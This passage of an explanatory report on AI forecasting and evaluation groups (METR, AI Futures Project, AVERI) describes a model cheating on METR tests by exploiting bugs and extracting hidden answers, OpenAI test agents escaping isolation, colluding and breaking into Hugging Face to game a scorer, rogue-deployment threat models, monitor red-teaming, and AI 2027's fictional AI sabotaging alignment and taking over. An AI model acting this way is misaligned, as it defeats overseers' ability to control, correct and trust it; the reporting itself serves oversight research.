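| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) |

The enlarged task set lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the trend looked steeper. The horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the original tasks, but every 131 days on the enlarged set, or every 89 days counting from 2024.

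In March 2026 METR corrected a software mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow and so exaggerated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction reduced those horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and the corrected doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days.

By then the models were becoming too capable for METR's tests. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and, on one task, extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore gave three estimates of the model's horizon. It was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures,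 71 hours if they were excluded (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Barnes co-wrote, updated the measure in November with a new collection that includes much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Month-long tasks are about two doublings away, so at that pace models would reach them around the middle of 2027, near the early end of the range METR gave in 2025.

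### How far to trust the curve

METR's chart has spread unusually widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote that many people first came across the argument for AI's importance through it. The International AI Safety Report also relies on the chart, as Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Until November, the chart was based on about 230 tasks.

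Critics first object that METR's original tasks are mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. METR accepts this. Its researchers found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that performance fell substantially when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. They also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons. The growth rate therefore seems to apply across fields better than the horizon in hours, which is not a measure of how well models do office work in general.

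The November update tested this weakness directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, called the more creative tests a welcome change and said the poor results on open-ended work did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These are only two kinds of task, but they are relevant to the danger METR worries about most, AI that automates AI research, because such a system would have to choose worthwhile questions as well as write code.

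A few tasks can also change a result substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the 228, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of AI research problems on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 may simply be very good at that kind of problem, in which case the headline figure partly reflected how many of them METR happened to include.

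Even without such surprises, the error bars often extend a factor of two in each direction. Some of the uncertainty comes from the fitted curve. METR tried replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line sooner. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

The human times are also noisy. About 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated on average, and correcting for this might cut the 12-hour figure by 25–40%. METR's analyst stressed that this adjustment was very uncertain, and still thought the choice of tasks was the biggest problem.

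Errors of this size matter less for the trend than for any single model. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, an estimate twice the true value is only about four months too early. Errors that grew as models improved would distort the trend more. There was some reason to fear this, because the long tasks were the weakest part of the collection. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on these long tasks illegitimate.

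Better long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting design. Because models are improving so fast, METR has to keep paying for longer tests.

The standard curve treats every doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty for a model. In a statistical critique from October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

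Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may come from the scale. But the scale does not explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. The horizon grew about twelvefold in that year, all of it above 30 minutes, where Fithian found the standard assumption close to correct.

### From testing models to examining companies

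A time horizon measures what a model can do, but not whether the company that owns it can keep it under control. METR began to address control with GPT-5 in 2025, when it added to its usual tests a checklist of questions for OpenAI about the model and its training. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) announced a plan to produce the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI.

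METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies shared models and internal information with METR, which organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. METR judged that the agents plausibly had all three. The report also assessed how well a rogue deployment could survive the companies' security measures.

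In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR called for companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigation, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. OpenAI agreed to an investigation, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at the company with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They published their account on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

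*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had made contact with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a research benchmark, many of which were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, shared what they learned, and divided up the work. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the scorer worked, whereas early reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers.

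OpenAI controlled what the outside investigators could examine. The scope excluded OpenAI's own handling of the incident and a later intrusion by agents into its infrastructure. The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in that might have missed other activity. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The exchange is a good reason to let outsiders in while an investigation is still open.

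No team could read so much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators disclosed that these assistants made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and might in principle have lied. These weaknesses make the finer details of what the attacking agents were reasoning about less trustworthy than the broad outline.

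METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the assessment informed the company's own analysis.

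*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reports that a three-week exercise at OpenAI that summer found several new weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal agents. The exercise involved deep access to OpenAI's systems and staff.

METR then spent months studying how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that progress on Anthropic's internal capability index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the change but had no decisive evidence.

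Readers could not judge that conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered.

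Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the published part of the assessment to argue that the company had already crossed that threshold. She was writing in her own name and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

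### Barnes's OpenAI equity and METR's role

Barnes, METR's founder, once held equity in OpenAI, one of the companies METR examines. She has written that she sold all of it to minimise any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have sold earlier, but OpenAI allowed sales only at intervals. It also refused to let her donate the equity, put it in a charitable fund or give it to another employee. In September 2021, while she was still unable to sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it.

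When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed a general release that contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. She remembers assuming that the clause could not possibly cover true and reasonable criticism. Lawyers later advised her that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI eventually told her by email that it would release her from the clause, but the contract required any change to be in a document signed by both sides, so the email's legal status was unclear.

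Barnes does not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, but she thinks the agreement probably had some influence, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who kept her word and could handle confidential information. In her experience, other pressures do more to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality agreements cover anything they learned at a lab. A lab can also become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

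All three pressures apply to METR, which needs the labs' cooperation to do its work. Barnes has suggested a way to help employees speak up, an idea she credits to Christiano. Labs would mark certain public commitments, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, and staff could anonymously attach corrections that would appear publicly beside those commitments.

Barnes wrote that METR had published a clarification specifically to dispel the idea, held by some people, that it officially oversaw all the labs and would warn the public if anything very worrying was going on. She feared that METR might otherwise make the labs look safer than they were. METR also lacked the staff to test every important model at short notice, and it did not want to discourage others from setting up rival evaluators.

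Barnes doubted that outside scrutiny was limited mainly by a shortage of capable evaluators. She wrote that it would be misleading to suggest that Anthropic was eager for more scrutiny but could find nobody useful to provide it. In her view, the labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's size. Some of what she wanted would have taken METR little effort, such as commenting on a lab's testing plans or placing an employee inside a company to observe.

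By 2026 METR had staff working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only by invitation. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications teams to approve the published text. Both sides understood the review as a check for secrets, and METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

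## Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

While much of METR's work depends on what the labs let it see, Daniel Kokotajlo mainly needed the freedom to publish. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that described year by year how he expected AI to develop. Much of the post held up well, even though he wrote it before ChatGPT existed. However, AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen. OpenAI hired him in 2022 as a governance researcher, and he worked on scenario planning.

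The post had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. The sequel did not appear while Kokotajlo was at OpenAI, where he had limited freedom to speculate in public, according to *Introducing AI 2027* by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He had joined hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work. He gradually lost confidence that the company would do so.

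### The agreement he refused to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which employees earned, or "vested", over time. People usually assume that vested equity is theirs to keep. But an exit letter from OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release in order to retain it. In return for signing, the employee got only the equity they had already earned. The release had several conditions:

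- The employee could not make disparaging statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise had no end date and no stated exception for criticism that was true.
- The employee had to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, an accountant and close family.
- If the employee broke either promise, OpenAI could take back the equity and claim its legal costs.
- The employee had to protect OpenAI's confidential information, a category broad enough to include "forecasts" and "philosophies".

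People who signed could still give information to government agencies, but not criticise the company in public.

Few outsiders knew about these terms until May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported them in Vox. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Kokotajlo had already refused to sign. According to Wikipedia, he stood to lose about $2 million in equity, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post listing former staff who might still be bound by the terms, counted only seven people who had publicly said they were not.

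Sam Altman apologised soon after the Vox report. He said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. His signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though that does not prove he had noticed the clause. He promised that departing employees would keep their vested equity whether or not they signed, and OpenAI began releasing former staff, including Beth Barnes, from their promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he turned the agreement down.

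In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI employees signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They argued that frontier labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that staff should be able to raise concerns about risk anonymously and without fear of reprisal.

### Starting the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to write the sequel. Some secondary sources date its founding to October 2024 and others to 2025. The group's own pages give no founding date, but its members' accounts point to 2024. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group, joined around the middle of that year, and Alexander started volunteering in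 October. The group was therefore at work by autumn 2024, and its first big publication came in 2025.

The AI Futures Project lists seven staff and gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

The group specialises in scenario forecasting, writing out one possible future in detail, with dates, numbers and decisions. Lifland thought people often said AI might take over without working out what that would involve. A detailed story gives critics something specific to dispute, but it is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere, since each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

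Choosing the most likely event at every step can make a scenario too normal. If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a forecaster who takes the months one at a time will always write that nothing strange happens, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%. The team tried to avoid this problem, and Lifland now thinks they should have included more surprises.

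### How they built *AI 2027*

The group published the scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It centers on a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, whose AI agents get better at coding through 2025 and 2026. China steals the lab's best model in early 2027. By the end of that year, AI systems doing AI research have produced superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging alignment research, and someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

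The story has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, misaligned AI systems gradually take control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, which turns out to work, though a small group may end up with enormous power. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a few months, but could not make the international politics believable.

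OpenAI probably would not have let an employee publish "AI 2027", because readers would have assumed that the fictional company OpenBrain represented OpenAI and that any dates in the story hinted at its plans.

Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and worked on the plot with Lifland and Larsen. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team listed hypotheses about the AI's goals and put the most likely one into the story, although Lifland recalls giving it only about a 10% or 20% chance.

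When the project began, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. The team built its detailed timing model late in the process, when moving the plot by a year would have required extensive rewriting. They used the model mostly to explain their reasoning rather than to set the story's dates. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031. The team kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year.

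### When AI takes over the coding

The first half of the model estimates when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman coder," a system as useful as a lab's entire coding staff would be with 30 times as many people, each working 30 times as fast. To do this, the group extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed how long a time horizon such a system would need.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Lifland gave 45% of the weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which he assumed each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. He gave the other 10% to slower growth.

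If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then infinitely many doublings take only a finite time:

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

With a first doubling of six months and r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. It takes ten years if r is 0.95 and fifty if r is 0.99. Lifland originally set r at 0.9 because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

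He has two arguments for superexponential growth. First, an AI that could beat the best person at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. Second, extending the horizon may require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. An AI that can plan and correct its mistakes through a 100-year project probably has most of the skills it needs for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many new skills.

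Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a date. When Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045, Lifland agreed that forecasters could not yet avoid this problem.

### How the speed-up feeds back

The second half of the model covers progress from automated coding to superintelligence. For each stage, the group estimated how long the lab's human researchers would need without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up AI would provide. Lifland gave Filan a rough example from memory. If people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and AI made research five times as fast, the stage would take about seven months. Later systems provide bigger speed-ups, so the remaining stages can go quickly even when they are harder.

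The speed-up estimates came partly from surveys about how much researchers differ in ability and how much losing computing power would slow them down. The estimates of how long humans alone would take were much rougher and started from Kokotajlo's own ideas.

The group has since rebuilt the model, and the new version shows the feedback more clearly. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and understand the results. By Lifland's recollection, unlimited coding labour would make software research only about 15 times as fast, because a lab would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. A lab with better taste learns more from each experiment, so the group expects better taste to drive any very fast takeoff.

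Two numbers determine whether that happens when the supply of chips is fixed. The first, β, measures how quickly research gets harder. To make its software ten times as efficient, a lab must increase its total accumulated research by β factors of ten. The second, M, measures how much the improved software helps. Each tenfold gain in efficiency gives the AI enough extra taste to increase the rate of research by M factors of ten. Together they give

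rate of research ∝ (accumulated research)^(M/β)

If M equals β, accumulated research grows exponentially. If M is 20% larger, each tenfold increase takes 37% less time than the one before, and the growth rate keeps rising until progress nears some physical or mathematical limit. If M is 20% smaller, each tenfold increase takes 58% longer than the one before, and the growth rate gradually falls.

In this model, whether an intelligence explosion happens therefore depends on which of two uncertain numbers is larger. The group estimates β from the history of AI progress since the 2010s. It estimates M by asking people how far the best researchers at a lab outperform the typical one, and by looking at how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields. Lifland said that almost nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves, the measurement he would most like to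 have.

### An error in the speed-up

A mistake in the original model made its predicted dates too early. The model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would be twice as fast. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort produces less progress later. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that sped up research a million times would achieve very little if nearly every possible improvement had already been made.

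Lifland found this problem after a reader, Peter Johnson, pointed out others. The pseudonymous writer titotal then published a long critique, having first shown it to Lifland to check for factual errors. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the rebuilt model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it projected less speed-up before that point.

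Another objection was that AI's current abilities hardly affected the forecast. This has some merit, because the starting horizon does not appear in T / (1 − r). A model that can do one-minute tasks and one that can do ten-hour tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day if their next doublings took equally long. Lifland replied that the critic's own graph showed medians from 2027 to 2035, which he considered very different results. His reply is a reasonable defence of the whole model, which also included ordinary exponential growth, but it does not answer the objection to the superexponential half.

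Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, but he rejected the broader suggestion that such forecasts have little value. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he argued that people cannot avoid betting on when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, must weigh a large upfront cost against benefits spread over a career. If the guess is explicit, other people can at least examine it. This is a good argument for making a forecast, but a weaker one for trusting a complicated model over a simple guess.

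### The forecasts against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February 2026, compared the scenario with what had happened. On quantitative measures, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few people would use them as personal assistants.

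The results varied a good deal:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading lab is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |

METR's 80% time horizon was growing slightly faster than in a correct run of the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the group's published graph. That graph was wrong, and its curve did not come from an actual run. The authors graded their own predictions, but they chose an averaging method that gave a lower score than counting each prediction equally, which would have given 75% in February.

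Their forecast dates moved later and then sharply earlier. In the table, AGI means AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. A superhuman AI researcher is a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median or most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
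| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Newspapers reported the first change as a retreat, and the group complained that the coverage contained substantial errors (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026). Some journalists had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo because the model's website showed Lifland's settings by default. The most likely year had also moved less than the median. If AGI does not arrive soon, growth in chips and staff will slow in the 2030s, which could delay AGI for a long time. This possibility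 makes the median later than the most likely year.

The April change shows how much these figures depend on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, reports that Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, the second change alone moves his forecast for full coding automation about six months earlier.

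By August the group wanted a better guide than time horizons, since nobody knew what horizon would be enough or whether any finite horizon would be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one keeps doubling, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. But uplift is getting hard to measure too, because engineers no longer want to work without AI for comparison.

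The November change came mainly from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

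They used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They could not establish why their model had not predicted the speed-up.

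Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, similarly thought the median for superintelligence might now be early 2028. But he relied on the same METR report, so his agreement adds little independent support. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3x to 3x. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of that range, the AI Futures Project may have moved its dates too far.

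The AI Futures Project trains no models and has little need to, because it works from public measurements, surveys, company revenues and estimates of chip supply. But it still depends on labs for some evidence. The most important evidence in its November update came from inside Anthropic, and the group had it only because Anthropic had given METR access.

### *AI 2040* and the case for delay

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, with Larsen as lead author. The new scenario describes what the authors think governments should do, whereas *AI 2027* described what they feared would happen. They want to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that people have time to solve the technical problems and prepare for lost jobs and concentrated power.

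Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project favor Plan A, an international deal to slow AI development in a way that the United States and China can each verify. Companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look: New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, that labs should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

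The authors wrote a scenario because doing so forced them to work out the rules and how each side might respond. *AI 2040* makes hopeful assumptions about governments, whereas *AI 2027* had made them about alignment. Axios noted obstacles including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo thought it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably would not listen.

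Time is now a bigger problem. While they were writing the scenario, Lifland expected it to show AGI arriving in about 2030 by default. Four months after publication, they expected AI to automate AI research in 2027, which would leave very little time to negotiate a treaty.

If China refuses a deal, the group would fall back on Plan B, in which the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

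### Why a six-week delay buys two or three days

The group also uses its model to judge what the labs do. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

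The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thought the model's estimate was slightly low.

The figure is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can spend those six weeks running experiments and improving their methods with the AI they already have, then apply what they learn when the run begins in January. They lose the extra help the new model would have given them if it had arrived six weeks sooner.

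A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, gives a sense of the scale. If the new model would make research 5% faster than the current one does, 42 days without it would mean losing about two days' worth of research. At 7% faster, the loss would be about three days.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that this would have a larger effect than the previous concession if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays add up because each model helps to build the next. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thought would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to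 five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with an AI model slightly worse than the newest one. Their results support Lifland's calculations but cannot show that the group's model is right, and only weeks before, it had badly underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic. Its ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than its estimates of the number of days.

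The group applied the same kind of analysis to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought the limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. One worry was that developers could game the measure, since a model that never predicted the letter Z would score badly on perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

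Lifland and Amodei also disagree about pausing AI development. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. He wants the labs to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a pause.

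## Miles Brundage's AVERI and the standards group Guidelight

Six months after Kokotajlo resigned, Miles Brundage left OpenAI for a partly similar reason: he could not publish everything he wanted to. He had spent more than six years there, first as a research scientist on the policy team, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser on the company's readiness for AGI. His teams started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and led work on its first system cards, the reports on risks and testing that come with new models.

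In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, an October 2024 post, Brundage gave several connected reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. He struggled to write about all the topics he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He did not object to such review in principle and had helped write several versions of the company's policy on it. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its staff every day. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

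Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree, since a company can be unready now and still be on course to be ready in time. His break with the company was much milder than Kokotajlo's, and he still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, especially for people interested in safety and security.

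The post also listed research problems he wanted to work on, including how a company can show that its systems are safe without giving away valuable or dangerous information. Developers who cannot check on one another tend to assume their rivals are cutting corners, which gives them a reason to do the same. In arms control, similarly, inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promises, while the country wants to protect its secrets.

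### A think tank for audits

Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026 to work on that problem. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. At that rate, the money raised would last about 14 months.

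AVERI's donors included Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes safety standards and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them. Current and former employees of frontier labs, none of them executives, also gave money. Brundage described them as people "who know where the bodies are buried" and who wanted more accountability. Their donations suggest that some insiders would welcome outside scrutiny, but also tie AVERI to people who may own shares in the companies it wants audited.

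That would be a serious conflict of interest for an auditor. AVERI designs and promotes audits, and Brundage said at the launch that it was not interested in conducting them. He expected existing accounting, assurance and testing firms, or new companies, to do that work.

### What an auditor would examine

AVERI launched alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). The co-authors included staff from METR and from two of AVERI's funders, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Under the proposal, an auditor would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Both tasks require access to non-public information, which distinguishes an audit from a review of published documents.

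The audit covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with building weapons;
- unintended behaviour, from deleting important files to escaping human control;
- theft of or tampering with models and data;
- harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

The team tested this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered every case that involved a frontier system and caused significant harm. The list leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

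Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve the main public chatbot without examining a riskier internal model. The company might later give an approved model a new tool or relax a filter. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for instance when software lets a model take many actions in a row. Safeguards on a public product also do little if a thief can copy the model from a poorly protected server and run it without them.

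The Hugging Face break-in six months later fits this argument. The agents responsible were part of an internal test, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered them. Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind* that OpenAI took at least a week to notice that the agents had escaped.

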